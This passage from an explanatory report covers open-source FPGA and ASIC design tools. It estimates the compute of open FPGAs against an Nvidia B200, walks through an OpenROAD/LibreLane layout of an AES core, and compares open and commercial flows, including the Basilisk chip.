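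So far these fabrics are small. A QuickLogic fabric on F4PGA's list has 24 by 24 tiles with 4,608 four-input LUTs, fewer than the larger iCE40 chips have. An open fabric also has to be manufactured like any other ASIC, so its designer depends on a foundry instead of an FPGA maker.

### Why the large chips lag behind

UltraScale+ came two generations after the 7-series, and open tools are closer to supporting it than the table suggests. The flow by gatecat can already place and route UltraScale+ designs, and it supports more hard blocks there than on the 7-series. Project Combine has finished mapping the positions of tiles and wires, and *Bitfiltrator* has located the bits that hold LUT, register and memory contents. The main gaps are the bits that control routing switches and hard-block settings, so Vivado still has to write the bitstream.

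Project U-Ray was meant to fill this gap but has not got far. F4PGA's *Project U-Ray* still has "TBD" next to most of its target chips, and the only one it lists without a question mark is the ZU3EG, a small part on a board that cost $249. The project began with chips that the free edition of Vivado supports so that anybody could help. The same policy would rule out Versal, which the free edition does not support. Few volunteers own a board with a large data-centre FPGA, and people who can afford one can probably also afford Vivado.

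An FPGA's size is also a problem for the software. In gatecat's flow, the database for a large Xilinx chip is several gigabytes because the program stores every connection between tiles separately. nextpnr's newer Himbächel framework should reduce the database's size. Placement and routing also slow down as designs grow. NLnet's *scalePNR* describes a grant for new placement and routing algorithms for large FPGAs, which ran until January 2026.

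Large chips are also less regular. Project Combine's *Device geometry* explains how fixed blocks interrupt the grid in the 7-series. A PCI Express block leaves a hole at least 25 tiles high. Horizontal wires jump across it, but vertical wires that meet its edge turn back. On some chips, transceivers replace part of the right edge, and the bitstream omits the columns missing from that region. A tool that assumed the usual layout would write data for them anyway.

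The biggest devices contain several silicon dies in one package. Some wires in a die's top and bottom rows continue onto the next die, so the database has to describe connections that a single-die chip lacks. According to *FPGA Bitstream Explained*, each die also has its own header, configuration data and closing commands in the bitstream file.

Hard blocks probably take the most work. A LUT is the same everywhere on the chip, but a transceiver or a PCI Express controller has a long list of settings that appear only once or a few times. Many of these settings interact, and a researcher may need expensive test equipment to find out whether a fast serial link works. On the 7-series, designers can build a memory controller from ordinary logic and fast input/output circuits, and open versions exist. Versal has fixed memory controllers and a fixed on-chip network that carries data between them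 and the rest of the chip. On FPGAs with stacked high-bandwidth memory, a design can reach that memory only through such controllers, so an open tool that could configure every LUT but not the controllers would leave the memory unusable.

Versal also loads its configuration differently from earlier chips, which makes old results less useful. For instance, AMD's *Bitstream Verify and Readback for FPGAs and MPSoCs* (2026) describes how Vivado can read back a chip's configuration and compare it with the original file, but notes that the procedure does not apply to Versal.

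Vivado also makes isolated changes difficult. Even with AI agents to write the fuzzers, researchers would need licences, boards and a lot of computer time. UltraScale+ seems likely to become open before Versal or Agilex, because outsiders have already finished several parts of the work.

### How much computing the largest open chip can do

Large FPGAs matter for AI rules mainly because someone might use them in place of restricted accelerators. Multiplying the number of hard multipliers on a chip by their highest clock speed gives an upper limit on how many multiply-accumulates it could perform per second. A multiply-accumulate, the main operation in a neural network, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.

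Xilinx's *7 Series FPGAs Data Sheet* (2020) gives the Kintex-7 480T 1,920 multipliers. The fastest version of the chip can clock them at 741 MHz:

1,920 × 741,000,000 ≈ 1.42 trillion multiply-accumulates per second

Xilinx advertises twice this figure, 2,845 billion, but that number is for a symmetrical filter, a signal-processing circuit in which two inputs can share one multiplication. Neural networks generally lack this symmetry.

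Nvidia rates its B200 accelerator at 4.5 quadrillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, without counting the extra speed it can get by skipping zeros. Nvidia counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so this is 2.25 quadrillion multiply-accumulates. The ratio is

2,250 trillion ÷ 1.42 trillion ≈ 1,580

A different open chip would still be slower than the B200. The largest Virtex-7 parts have 3,600 multipliers, less than double the 480T's total. A GateMate A25 could form at most 6,320 multipliers of 18 bits if it used every element, and they would have to run at 225 MHz to equal the 480T. Nvidia's newer Rubin generation is faster than the B200.

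The ratio leaves out several factors, some of which would lower it and others raise it. The Kintex multipliers handle numbers of 25 and 18 bits, which is more precision than an 8-bit calculation needs, and a designer can narrow the gap somewhat by building extra 8-bit multipliers out of LUTs. But a complete design would be unlikely to reach 741 MHz. At 200 MHz, the FPGA performs only 0.38 trillion operations per second, and the ratio grows to about 5,900.

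Memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. A standard 64-bit DDR3-1600 memory module supplies 12.8 gigabytes per second, while the memory in a B200 supplies about 8,000, 625 times as much. A language model normally has to read all of its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 600 million 8-bit weights reads 0.6 gigabytes per token, so one DDR3 module could support at most 21 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a chat. A model with 70 billion such weights would need more than five seconds per token, even if the board had room for it.

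On paper, 1,580 of these FPGAs would match one B200. If each used 20 watts, they would draw about 32 kilowatts, compared with roughly one kilowatt for the B200. Training a large model also requires chips to exchange data constantly. Each 480T has 32 transceivers that run at up to 12.5 gigabits per second, for a total of 50 gigabytes per second in each direction if the open tools can use all of them at full speed. A B200 can send 900 gigabytes per second to other GPUs, so a cluster of Kintex-7 chips would fall even further behind than the peak figures suggest.

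*openTPU*, an open-source, AI-developed accelerator by FeSens, runs small language models from the Qwen3 and LFM2.5 families on a Kintex-7 card. The project being open-source does not necessarily mean that open tools generated its bitstream.

Since November 2025, a grant described in NLnet's *Open-source accelerator platform for large FPGAs* has supported an attempt to run an AI accelerator on an FPGA entirely without vendor software. The project plans to attach a cheap Kintex-7 card to a Raspberry Pi, add open PCI Express and DDR3 memory controllers, and use openXC7 to build an existing accelerator called ZTAchip. The planned demonstrations include recognising objects in video and running a language model locally. According to the grant description, the open tools have "not yet caught up" with the affordable Kintex-7 cards now on sale, and one of the project's aims is to make it easier for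 large designs to reach their target clock speed.

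## How do OpenROAD and OpenLane produce a layout that a foundry will accept?

OpenROAD, the main open-source tool for ASICs, turns a netlist into a layout that obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules. It comes from a project led by the University of California San Diego. OpenLane and its successor, LibreLane, run Yosys, OpenROAD and several checking programs in a fixed order, and the engineer configures them all in one file.

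Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 1* and the later parts of the course use the same example, a core for the standard encryption method AES with a wrapper that lets a processor control it. The course lays out this design for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. The finished core has about 20,000 logic gates and flip-flops, which is small by commercial standards but large enough to cause most of the usual problems.

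### Synthesis and floorplan

LibreLane starts with Verilator, which checks the Verilog for common mistakes. Yosys then synthesises the circuit much as it does for an FPGA, except that ABC maps the logic to standard cells instead of LUTs. The cell library lists the area and delay of every cell, so ABC can trade area against delay. LibreLane offers nine synthesis strategies, four that aim to reduce area and five that aim to reduce delay, and the course uses one of the latter.

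The engineer must also specify how fast the circuit should run. The AES core has a clock period of 25 nanoseconds, or 40 MHz. The course sets stricter limits during layout than at sign-off. A signal must switch within 0.75 nanoseconds while OpenROAD places and routes the design, but the final check allows 1.5 nanoseconds. Wire delays are only estimates until late in the flow, and the stricter limit allows for errors in them.

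For the floorplan, OpenROAD calculates the core's size from the total cell area and a target utilisation, the share of the core that the cells may fill. The course lowers the target from the default 50% to 40% because the AES logic is dense and needs space for wiring. At 40%, cells with a total area of 256,000 square microns need a core of 640,000 square microns, about the size of the core in this design.

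OpenROAD then divides the core into rows for the standard cells. It adds tap cells at regular intervals to connect the silicon under the transistors to the power supply. It also assigns the input and output pins to positions on the edge that keep the wires short. According to OpenROAD's review of its 2024 work, the pin placer can use simulated annealing or the Hungarian method, an exact algorithm for matching items to slots.

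The last part of the floorplan is the power grid. A module called pdngen draws metal straps across the rows to supply every cell. In the AES core, the straps run vertically on the fourth metal layer, and the engineer keeps the fifth layer empty because the surrounding chip uses it for its own power supply.

If the straps are too thin or too far apart, some cells receive too little voltage. OpenROAD can calculate the voltage drop once the layout is complete. The worst drop in the AES core is 0.8 millivolts from a 1.6-volt supply, or 0.05%. The course gives 2 to 5% as the usual limit, so the grid could have been much thinner.

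### Placement

Global placement gives each cell an approximate position. OpenROAD uses a method called RePlAce, which looks for positions that minimise

W + λD

where W is the estimated length of all the wires and D measures how crowded the cells are. To calculate D, the placer treats each cell as an electric charge in proportion to its area. Like charges repel, so cells in a crowded region push each other outwards. The weight λ starts small, which lets connected cells bunch together. The placer then raises it step by step until the cells have spread out enough to fit.

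RePlAce dates from 2018, and researchers have since adapted it to run on graphics processors. *Intro, Logistics, and OpenROAD* (Kahng, 2026) describes a test in which the adapted version placed a four-core processor with 827,000 cells in 32 seconds, compared with 387 seconds for the original.

Short wires don't help if too many of them need the same space, so the placer estimates how much wire each part of the chip will have to hold. Suppose the cells on one connection fit inside a box 20 microns wide and 10 microns high. The connection needs about 30 microns of wire, which the placer spreads evenly over the box's 200 square microns, for a density of 0.15 microns of wire per square micron. Adding up the densities for all the connections shows where the wiring will be too tight. According to OpenROAD's 2024 review, this estimate took 0.2 seconds for one processor, while the trial routing it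 replaced took 8 seconds, and the final layouts were just as good.

Detailed placement then moves each cell to a legal position in a row. In an OpenROAD tutorial, a test design with two buffers illegally placed at the same coordinates has seven rule violations after routing, including a short circuit. When the user moves one buffer and routes the design again, there are none.

During this stage, OpenROAD also inserts buffers to drive long wires and replaces some cells with stronger versions. Each change affects the timing of other paths, so the timing analyser and the placer need up-to-date information from each other. Kahng and Spyrou's *The OpenROAD Project* explains that all the modules share one in-memory database, OpenDB. When one module changes the netlist or moves a cell, the others get the new data immediately. This lets the software try thousands of changes per second, which would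 be impossible if the modules had to exchange files.

### The clock tree

The AES core has 2,995 flip-flops, and the clock should reach all of them at nearly the same moment. If it reaches one late, new data from the previous flip-flop can arrive before the old value has been stored. Slowing the clock does not fix this error, called a hold violation, so the chip may be useless at any speed.

OpenROAD groups nearby flip-flops into clusters and connects them to the clock through a tree of buffers with branches of similar length. The AES core's tree contains 549 clock buffers and 90 inverters. It uses about 28% of the core's power because the clock switches in every cycle, even when the circuit is idle. After building the tree, OpenROAD checks the timing again and adds small delays to paths that are too fast.

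### Routing

Routing happens in two stages. The global router divides the chip into a coarse grid and decides which squares and metal layers each connection will pass through. Kahng explains in *Routing* (2025) that the global router outputs three-dimensional guides, which the detailed router has to follow while obeying the design rules.

The detailed router, TritonRoute, draws the metal wires. It assigns each wire to a track, looks for short circuits and wires that are too close together, reroutes the faulty wires, and repeats this up to 64 times. According to Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 3*, this is the slowest step in the flow, taking 30 to 90 minutes on the AES core, depending on the computer.

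Between the two stages, OpenROAD deals with a problem that occurs only during manufacturing. The foundry etches each metal layer with plasma, and long wires collect electric charge from it. If a wire leads to a transistor's gate, the charge can destroy the thin insulation under the gate. Foundries therefore limit the ratio of the wire's area to the gate's area. In SkyWater's process, the limit for the third metal layer is 400, and the worst connection in the AES core had a ratio of 4,364.

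One repair is to attach a diode, which drains the charge into the silicon. Another is to route part of the wire through a higher layer, so that the long lower piece is not yet connected to the gate when the factory etches it. The AES core had no violations left after repair, and its finished layout contains 959 diodes. The 2024 version of OpenROAD uses more layer changes, which reduced the number of diodes by 38% with one of SkyWater's cell libraries.

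The repair can leave a few violations. foss-eda-tools' *manufacturability report*, which OpenLane generated for another design, lists three connections above the limit in a block that passed its other checks.

### Extraction and timing

When the wiring is complete, OpenROAD fills the gaps in the rows with filler cells. They keep the power rails continuous and help the factory polish the wafer evenly. Silicon Sprint gives the final contents of the AES core:

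| Kind of cell | Number | Area (square microns) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates and inverters | 16,908 | 163,415 |
| Flip-flops | 2,995 | 78,697 |
| Signal buffers | 7,343 | 45,591 |
| Clock buffers and inverters | 639 | 8,429 |
| Antenna diodes | 959 | 2,400 |
| Tap cells | 9,176 | 11,481 |
| Filler cells | 97,238 | 331,154 |
| Total | 135,258 | 641,167 |

Filler takes up just over half the area. Excluding filler, taps and diodes, more than a quarter of the cells are buffers or clock cells, which make signals arrive quickly enough and at the right time but don't compute anything.

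A module called OpenRCX then calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires as drawn. It divides the AES core's 27,332 connections into 161,601 segments. A segment's resistance depends on its length, width and layer, and its capacitance depends mostly on how close the segment is to other wires and to the silicon below.

OpenSTA, the timing analyser, uses these figures to add up the delays along every path. It does so for nine sets of conditions, because transistors and wires vary from chip to chip, and heat or low voltage slows them down. The result for each path is its slack, the time to spare before the signal would arrive too late or too early. A negative slack is a violation. These are the lowest slacks between flip-flops for three of the nine cases:

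| Transistors, temperature and voltage | Wiring | Too late (ns to spare) | Too early (ns to spare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 100 °C, 1.60 V | worst case | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Typical, 25 °C, 1.80 V | nominal | 12.88 | 0.25 |
| Fast, −40 °C, 1.95 V | worst case | 16.94 | 0.10 |

In the typical case, signals between flip-flops need 25 − 12.88 = 12.12 nanoseconds, so that part of the circuit could run at about 82 MHz. The course still rates the core at 40 MHz because a slow chip has less than a nanosecond to spare when hot.

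The timing passed, but OpenSTA found 15 places where a signal switched too slowly and four outputs with too much capacitance to drive. The engineer had to address these by hand, adding ten buffers to the configuration file, plus four more to make two fast paths safer. LibreLane inserted the buffers and rerouted the affected wires. The course then went on to the geometric checks with two slow signals and one overloaded output remaining, violations small enough that an experienced engineer might accept them.

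### The final checks

Magic and KLayout independently convert the layout to GDSII. LibreLane then compares the two files layer by layer and reports any shape that appears in only one. It found no differences for the AES core.

Magic and KLayout also run the design rule check. LibreLane's *Newcomers' Tutorial* explains that each catches violations that the other misses. A typical rule sets the minimum distance between two shapes on the first metal layer. For the layout-versus-schematic check, Magic extracts a netlist from the layout, and a program called Netgen compares it with the netlist from the design flow. The AES core had no design rule violations, and its two netlists matched exactly.

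These checks establish that the factory can make the layout and that the layout contains the intended circuit. Like the checks in commercial software, they do not cover the circuit's purpose.

### How long it takes

The flow runs quickly on small designs. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD* records a full run that took 87 seconds for a circuit that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Global placement took 35 seconds and routing took 46. Detailed routing used the most memory, about 2.4 gigabytes.

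OpenROAD's tutorial lays out Ibex, a small 32-bit processor core, in SkyWater's process. This takes about eight minutes on a computer with eight cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. The slowest path exceeds the target clock period of 17.4 nanoseconds by 0.99 nanoseconds. A circuit that misses its target like this can still be manufactured, but it has to run more slowly, in this case at about 54 MHz instead of 57.

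An engineer who wants a better result can change the settings and run the flow again, or use OpenROAD's AutoTuner, which runs many versions in parallel and uses the results to choose the next settings. In Kahng's example with Ibex, the settings allow more than a billion combinations. After several hundred trials, the clock period had fallen from 20.9 to 16.2 nanoseconds and the power by 45%. Commercial tools normally require a separate licence for each parallel run, while OpenROAD does not. However, a layout tuned this way may still be worse than one from commercial software.

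### A military research project

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its IDEA programme in June 2018 to develop software that could turn a circuit description into a manufacturable layout in 24 hours without human involvement. The layouts were supposed to match the speed, power and area that human experts could achieve. OpenROAD was one of twelve projects in the programme. According to OpenROAD's documentation, the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm took part, along with several universities.

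Doctoral students and postdocs at four universities were originally supposed to write the tools. *Open-Source EDA*, a 2020 paper by Kahng, reports that within nine months the project clearly needed an experienced software architect from industry. The project reallocated money to hire several industry veterans. It also spent more than a year looking for a suitable database, until it obtained the code of Athena Design Systems, a start-up from the mid-2000s. OpenRCX came from the same code. The team then merged nearly 20 separate programs into one.

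The project also used commercial software to check the quality of OpenROAD's results. To avoid breaking the vendors' licence terms, only a group of design advisers separate from OpenROAD's developers ran these tools.

By July 2019 the flow could produce a rule-clean layout for a 65-nanometre process. In May 2020 the start-up Efabless used OpenROAD for a real chip, striVe, which contained a small processor and one kilobyte of memory. In July 2020 the project produced a rule-clean layout, though not yet a working chip, in GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process. This was important because 12-nanometre transistors are three-dimensional and have far more complicated layout rules than those at 130 nanometres.

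On the goal of matching human experts, Kahng wrote that commercial tools are designed to produce the best possible circuit, while OpenROAD is designed to be as easy to use as possible. He called these "two different universes".

### OpenLane, Caravel and the end of Efabless

Google and SkyWater announced SKY130, their open 130-nanometre design kit, in June 2020. Efabless supplied much of what beginners still lacked. Its OpenLane package combined OpenROAD with the other programs. Its ready-made Caravel chip had a processor, connection pads and an empty area for the user's own circuit, so beginners did not have to design a whole chip. The AES core's wrapper is designed to fit into Caravel.

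Google also paid for shuttles, production runs in which many designs share a wafer. OpenLane produced more than 40 of the designs on an early shuttle. The OpenROAD project now reports over 600 tapeouts through the Google-sponsored shuttles and Efabless's chipIgnite programme. Mohamed Kassem, CEO of NativeChips, credits OpenLane with more than 800 tapeouts in a testimonial on FOSSi Foundation's *A powerful and versatile ASIC infrastructure library*, LibreLane's home page.

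OpenLane was easy to use but hard to extend. *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (Gaber, 2025) describes it as a collection of scripts that changed shared data haphazardly. An invalid setting could crash the flow at an unpredictable later point. Gaber and colleagues at Efabless began a complete rewrite in 2022 and quietly released it as OpenLane 2 in February 2024, but they did not want to recommend it until they had tested chips made with it. They finished the tests about a year later, and Efabless shut down within days for lack of money.

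The software was open-source, so people could keep using it after Efabless closed and its manufacturing service ended. Gaber could also continue the work at the FOSSi Foundation, a non-profit for open chip design. The foundation released it as LibreLane in the summer of 2025. ChipFoundry, started by former Efabless employees, adopted LibreLane for its shuttles. So did Tiny Tapeout, which puts many very small designs on one chip.

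Each step in LibreLane reads the complete state of a design and saves a new one without changing the old, so an engineer can go back to any point and continue from there. The AES course relies on this to add buffers after routing. Users can also replace a step with their own, which lets open and commercial tools work in the same flow. Engineers at Efabless, for example, inserted Synopsys's synthesis and timing programs when they wanted a slightly faster chip.

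### Who pays for OpenROAD now

DARPA's funding ended on 31 December 2023. Precision Innovations, a company that sells support for OpenROAD, has maintained the software since then. A non-profit, the OpenROAD Initiative, now oversees the project with money from a US National Science Foundation programme that helps open-source projects set up lasting management. In August 2026, Google (2026) announced that it had joined the Initiative at the highest membership level and taken a seat on its board.

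Kahng reported in a 2026 lecture that 176 contributors had made more than 38,000 changes to the code. The project therefore no longer depends on one government programme, but it does depend on a small group of specialists. In his earlier paper, he dismissed the idea that users of open-source design software can fix its bugs themselves, because very few have the skills.

### Why the design kit matters as much as the software

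Almost every number in the AES example depends on SkyWater's design kit. Yosys reads the size and speed of each cell from the kit, and TritonRoute reads the minimum spacing between wires. The kit also supplies the antenna limit of 400, the electrical properties of the wires, and the rules that Magic and KLayout check. It contains the internal layout of every standard cell, which the software copies into the final file. OpenROAD works with any foundry's process, but it needs this information to produce a manufacturable layout.

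The 87-second run of the greatest-common-divisor circuit used Nangate45, an open kit for an imaginary 45-nanometre process. The flow produced a complete GDSII file, but no foundry has a production line for that process. ASAP7, from Arizona State University, is a similar research kit with realistic rules for 7-nanometre chips. Both are useful for comparing designs or testing software.

| Kit | Process | Access | Can a foundry make the chip? |
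|---|---|---|---|
| SKY130 | SkyWater, 130 nm | open | yes |
| GF180MCU | GlobalFoundries, 180 nm | open | yes |
| IHP SG13G2 | IHP, 130 nm, with fast transistors for radio circuits | open | yes |
| ICsprout55 | ICsprout (China), 55 nm | open | yes |
| Nangate45 | imaginary, 45 nm | open | no |
| ASAP7 | imaginary, 7 nm | open | no |
| TSMC65, GF55 | TSMC, 65 nm; GlobalFoundries, 55 nm | non-disclosure agreement | yes |
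| Intel22, Intel16 | Intel, 22 and 16 nm | non-disclosure agreement | yes |
| GF12 | GlobalFoundries, 12 nm | non-disclosure agreement | yes |

LibreLane supports SKY130, GF180MCU and SG13G2 directly, but a user would have to write a configuration before using it with ICsprout55.

OpenROAD also works with the closed kits in the table, but the project cannot distribute the kits or its configuration files for them. Users have to get the kit from the foundry and write the files themselves. A foundry can therefore prevent a customer from designing for its process by withholding the kit, even if all the customer's software is free.

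Secrecy also slows development. OpenROAD runs one set of tests in public and another, with confidential foundry data, on a private system. If an outside contributor's change breaks the 12-nanometre flow, the contributor cannot see the results, so a team member who is covered by the confidentiality agreement and has had security training has to find the fault. Users of closed kits often cannot send in the design that caused a problem, although commercial vendors routinely receive such test cases.

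Researchers who use an open kit can publish all their design files. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024), a paper about a Linux-capable processor made with open tools, lists the free exchange of netlists and layouts among the advantages. Others can then repeat the work or check that a finished layout matches its source code.

For anyone who wants to control what people design, the more important difference is that people can use open kits anonymously. A foundry that requires a non-disclosure agreement learns who its customer is before the design work starts, but anyone can download SKY130 and finish a layout without contacting SkyWater. Kahng and Spyrou, whose work the US military funded, presented this as a benefit because designers would not have to explain their aims to vendors, which helps "when secrecy is needed". The foundry still sees the layout when the customer orders chips.

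Kahng and Spyrou expected foundries to open more of their kits to attract customers. Some have, but only for older processes, and none of the manufacturable open kits in the table is finer than 55 nanometres.

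## How far are open ASIC flows from commercial ones?

On the same design and process, open tools usually produce a chip with 1.2 to 2 times the cell area and around twice the power of one made with commercial tools. Its clock is typically only a little slower. Most published comparisons use mature processes or research kits, so they provide little evidence of how open tools would perform on the processes used for today's fastest chips.

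### A Linux processor made with open tools

Most chips made with open tools are small. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna built a much larger one, Basilisk, a 64-bit processor that can run Linux. It uses RISC-V, a free instruction set, and has a memory controller, USB ports and a video output. The finished chip covers 34 square millimetres in IHP's open 130-nanometre process, and its standard cells occupy the area of 1.1 million small NAND gates, the usual unit of circuit size. In *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) measured it running at 62 MHz at its normal 1.2 volts and at up to 102 MHz at 1.64 volts. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (November 2026) still called it the largest chip made entirely with open tools, an open process design kit and open source code.

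The open flow did badly at first. *Insights from Basilisk* reports that when the team reran the scripts for Iguana, an earlier version of the chip, the layout still had hundreds of design rule violations after routing. Synthesis took 5.4 hours and 217 gigabytes of memory, and produced a circuit that could run at only 33 MHz. Yosys also could not read the source code, which is in SystemVerilog, a newer version of Verilog. The team had to simplify the code with a chain of other programs until they developed an add-on that lets Yosys read it directly.

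Some of the wasted area came from a common operation, selecting one word from a row of words. If each word has 9 bits, word number n starts at bit 9n. Yosys built a shifter that could start at any bit, although the design needed only multiples of 9. The team fixed this by padding each word to 16 bits. Every starting position is then a multiple of 16, so the parts of the shifter that move data by 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits are never used, and Yosys removes them along with the padding.

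The biggest gain came from ABC, the logic optimiser inside Yosys. Yosys had not passed on two settings that ABC needs to calculate each cell's delay, so ABC had treated all gates as equally fast. The team fixed this and gave ABC a library of efficient circuits for functions of up to six inputs, which it substitutes wherever the same function occurs. They also designed a faster circuit for the critical path, which multiplies two 53-bit numbers and adds two more numbers to the product.

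| | Original flow | With better word selection | With ABC changes | With faster arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area (million gates) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Clock after synthesis (MHz) | 33 | 37 | 71 | 77 |
| Gates on the longest path | 182 | 149 | 54 | 51 |
| Synthesis time (hours) | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 217 | 105 | 76 | 75 |

The layout needed work too. With its default settings, OpenROAD spread the cells evenly and left too little room for wires in dense parts such as the boot memory. The team made the placer respond to crowding earlier and moved some wiring off the two lowest metal layers. They also replaced 36 memory blocks with 24 larger ones and used more, narrower power straps. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2024), a short paper from before the tapeout, adds that they changed the standard cells in IHP's kit to make them easier to wire.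 The final layout had no rule violations, and more tuning reduced the chip from 39 to 34 square millimetres.

Even after all this, *Insights from Basilisk* puts the logic area and critical path only "within 50 %" of a commercial synthesis run on the same design. The gap is smaller when counted in gates, as Basilisk's longest path has 51 and that of a chip built on the same platform with commercial tools has 46. The finished Basilisk chip is about a fifth slower than the 77 MHz estimated after synthesis, probably in part because that estimate does not include the real wires.

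### The same design in both sets of tools

*Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, based on two blocks of a chip for particle-physics experiments. One block filters out noise common to many sensor channels, and the other is a controller that packs the data into frames. The team ran the same source code through the open tools Yosys and OpenROAD and through Cadence's commercial tools, with IHP's open kit and a 50 MHz clock for both.

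| Block | Measure | Open | Commercial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise filter | Cell area (mm²) | 0.343 | 0.161 | 2.1 |
| | Power (mW) | 15.8 | 4.74 | 3.3 |
| | Standard cells | 7,886 | 5,976 | 1.3 |
| Controller | Cell area (mm²) | 0.029 | 0.019 | 1.5 |
| | Power (mW) | 4.37 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| | Standard cells | 828 | 497 | 1.7 |

The power figures come from simulation. In the noise filter, the open tools used a third more cells but more than twice the area, so the average cell was 1.6 times as large. The open tools may have used stronger cells than the circuit needed. The study does not show which tools could produce a faster chip, because both flows had a 50 MHz target.

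Jiang, Kahng and colleagues (2026) provide data on speed in *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research*. They built an AES core, the Ibex processor and a JPEG image encoder with OpenROAD and with an unnamed commercial flow, then measured the results with the same Cadence program. They used Nangate45 and ASAP7, research kits for hypothetical 45- and 7-nanometre processes. The ratios below are calculated from their figures. A ratio above 1 means the open result was larger, drew more power or ran slower.

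| Design | Kit | Cell area | Power | Delay of slowest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES core | 45 nm | 1.25 | 2.3 | 1.03 |
| Ibex | 45 nm | 1.34 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| JPEG encoder | 45 nm | 1.38 | 1.8 | 1.17 |
| AES core | 7 nm | 1.59 | 4.7 | 1.09 |
| Ibex | 7 nm | 1.55 | 2.1 | 1.06 |
| JPEG encoder | 7 nm | 1.60 | 1.9 | 0.99 |

Jiang and colleagues meant to demonstrate a benchmarking system, and they warn against treating their results as a contest between tools. Still, the area gap is consistently wider in the 7-nanometre kit, where the open layouts also had between 161 and 1,249 rule violations and the commercial ones had at most three. However, the researchers stopped routing after 20 rounds, and OpenROAD normally allows up to 64, so more rounds might have removed some of the violations.

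They also swapped individual tools to find the source of the gap, using the AES core on a stack of two 45-nanometre dies. The all-commercial version used 20.3 milliwatts. Power rose to 38.8 milliwatts when Yosys replaced the commercial synthesis program, but only to 24.6 when OpenROAD replaced all the commercial layout tools instead. Most of the extra power on this design therefore came from synthesis. *ForgeEDA* (2025) also found a large gap in synthesis. On 16 designs, Yosys produced circuits with 1.77 times the area and 1.20 times the delay of those from Synopsys's Design Compiler, and it failed to read four others.

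The choice of process affects a chip's area and speed more than the choice of software does. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the Ibex that OpenROAD made with the 7-nanometre kit has one-ninth the cell area of the one that commercial tools made at 45 nanometres, and is twice as fast.

### What people have manufactured

The counts of over 600 and over 800 tapeouts with open tools sound impressive, but most of these chips are small. *Insights from Basilisk* estimates that designs for Efabless's Caravel chip usually have fewer than 150,000 gates and fill only 10 to 30% of the area available. Sauter and colleagues list the following 130-nanometre chips made with open flows:

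| Chip | Design kit | Area (mm²) | Logic (thousand gates) | Measured clock (MHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | IHP, open | 34.4 | 1,140 | 62 |
| HEP security chip | IHP, closed | 13.7 | 230 | 25 |
| Ghazi | SKY130 | 6.9 | about 200 | 12.5 |
| MLEM | IHP, open | 5.0 | 102 | 80 |
| Ibtida | SKY130 | 2.6 | 94 | not given |
| GreenRio | SKY130 | 2.0 | 53 | 80 |

MLEM, a simple microcontroller, reused Basilisk's improved flow. Synthesis took under seven minutes and layout under an hour, so later teams can use Basilisk's improvements without repeating the work.

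There is much less evidence from finer processes. *Supply Chain and Hardware Security using Open-source Solutions* (The OpenROAD Project, 2024) reports that Mehdi Saligane of the University of Michigan taped out a chip in Intel's 16-nanometre process. OpenROAD produced the chip's AES core, Ibex processor and temperature sensor, but the report includes no measurements from the chip. According to *Insights from Basilisk*, the Chinese open toolset iEDA has produced layouts at 28 nanometres. Kahng and Spyrou note that OpenROAD's rule-clean 12-nanometre layout of 2020 depended on standard cells and memories from Arm and connection circuits from Invecas.

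At 130 nanometres, open software can do the final checks, but many engineers still want to check timing with a second tool. Basilisk's designers measured the speed of their netlists in a commercial synthesis tool, and Freitas and colleagues could simulate their circuits with exact gate delays only in the commercial environment. Kahng and Spyrou compared OpenROAD's timing analysis with a commercial program's on a 12-nanometre JPEG encoder and found that OpenROAD's results were on the cautious side. Cautious results make a chip look slower than it is, which is safer than making it look faster.

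### What is missing on advanced processes

A foundry supplies its layout rules as code for a particular checking program. On advanced processes this is usually a commercial program, such as Siemens's Calibre, and the foundry certifies the two together. A layout that passes an open checker still has to pass the certified one, so a customer without a licence for it needs someone else to run the check.

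The rules also become harder to satisfy. On the finest layers of an advanced chip, neighbouring wires can be too close together to print in one exposure, so the factory divides the layer between two or more masks, a technique called multi-patterning. The layout software has to assign every shape to a mask and put shapes that are too close together on different masks. If three shapes are all too close to each other, two masks cannot separate them, and the router has to move one. In January 2024 the OpenROAD Project still planned to improve routing for processes below 12 nanometres and to analyse timing and electrical noise more accurately.

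Timing analysis has to account for small differences between transistors on the same chip. Suppose a path has 25 gates, each with an average delay of 20 picoseconds and a standard deviation of 1 picosecond. Treating every gate as three standard deviations slow adds 25 × 3 = 75 picoseconds to the average total of 500. But if the gates vary independently, slow and fast ones partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the whole path is then √25 × 1 = 5 picoseconds, so a three-deviation margin is only 15 picoseconds. Adding up the worst cases wastes the other 60 picoseconds, or 12% of the average delay. The statistical calculation requires the foundry's data on how much each cell varies, and those data are confidential for advanced processes.

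Chips also need parts that synthesis cannot produce. Designers usually get memory blocks from a licensed generator, which creates a block of the size they request. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) suggests that the biggest hurdle may be the high-speed circuits that connect a chip to its memory or to another chip. These mix digital and analogue parts, and experts have to design them for a specific manufacturing process. Basilisk avoids them by using an all-digital memory link that carries at most 124 megabytes per second, about a hundredth of what a standard DDR3-1600 module supplies.

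Analogue design is possible with open tools but takes more manual work. Freitas and colleagues designed an oscillator that reached 2.65 GHz in simulation. Cadence's software could enforce the symmetry the layout needs, but with the open tools the researchers had to group the transistors by hand and route them repeatedly.

### AI agents that design chips

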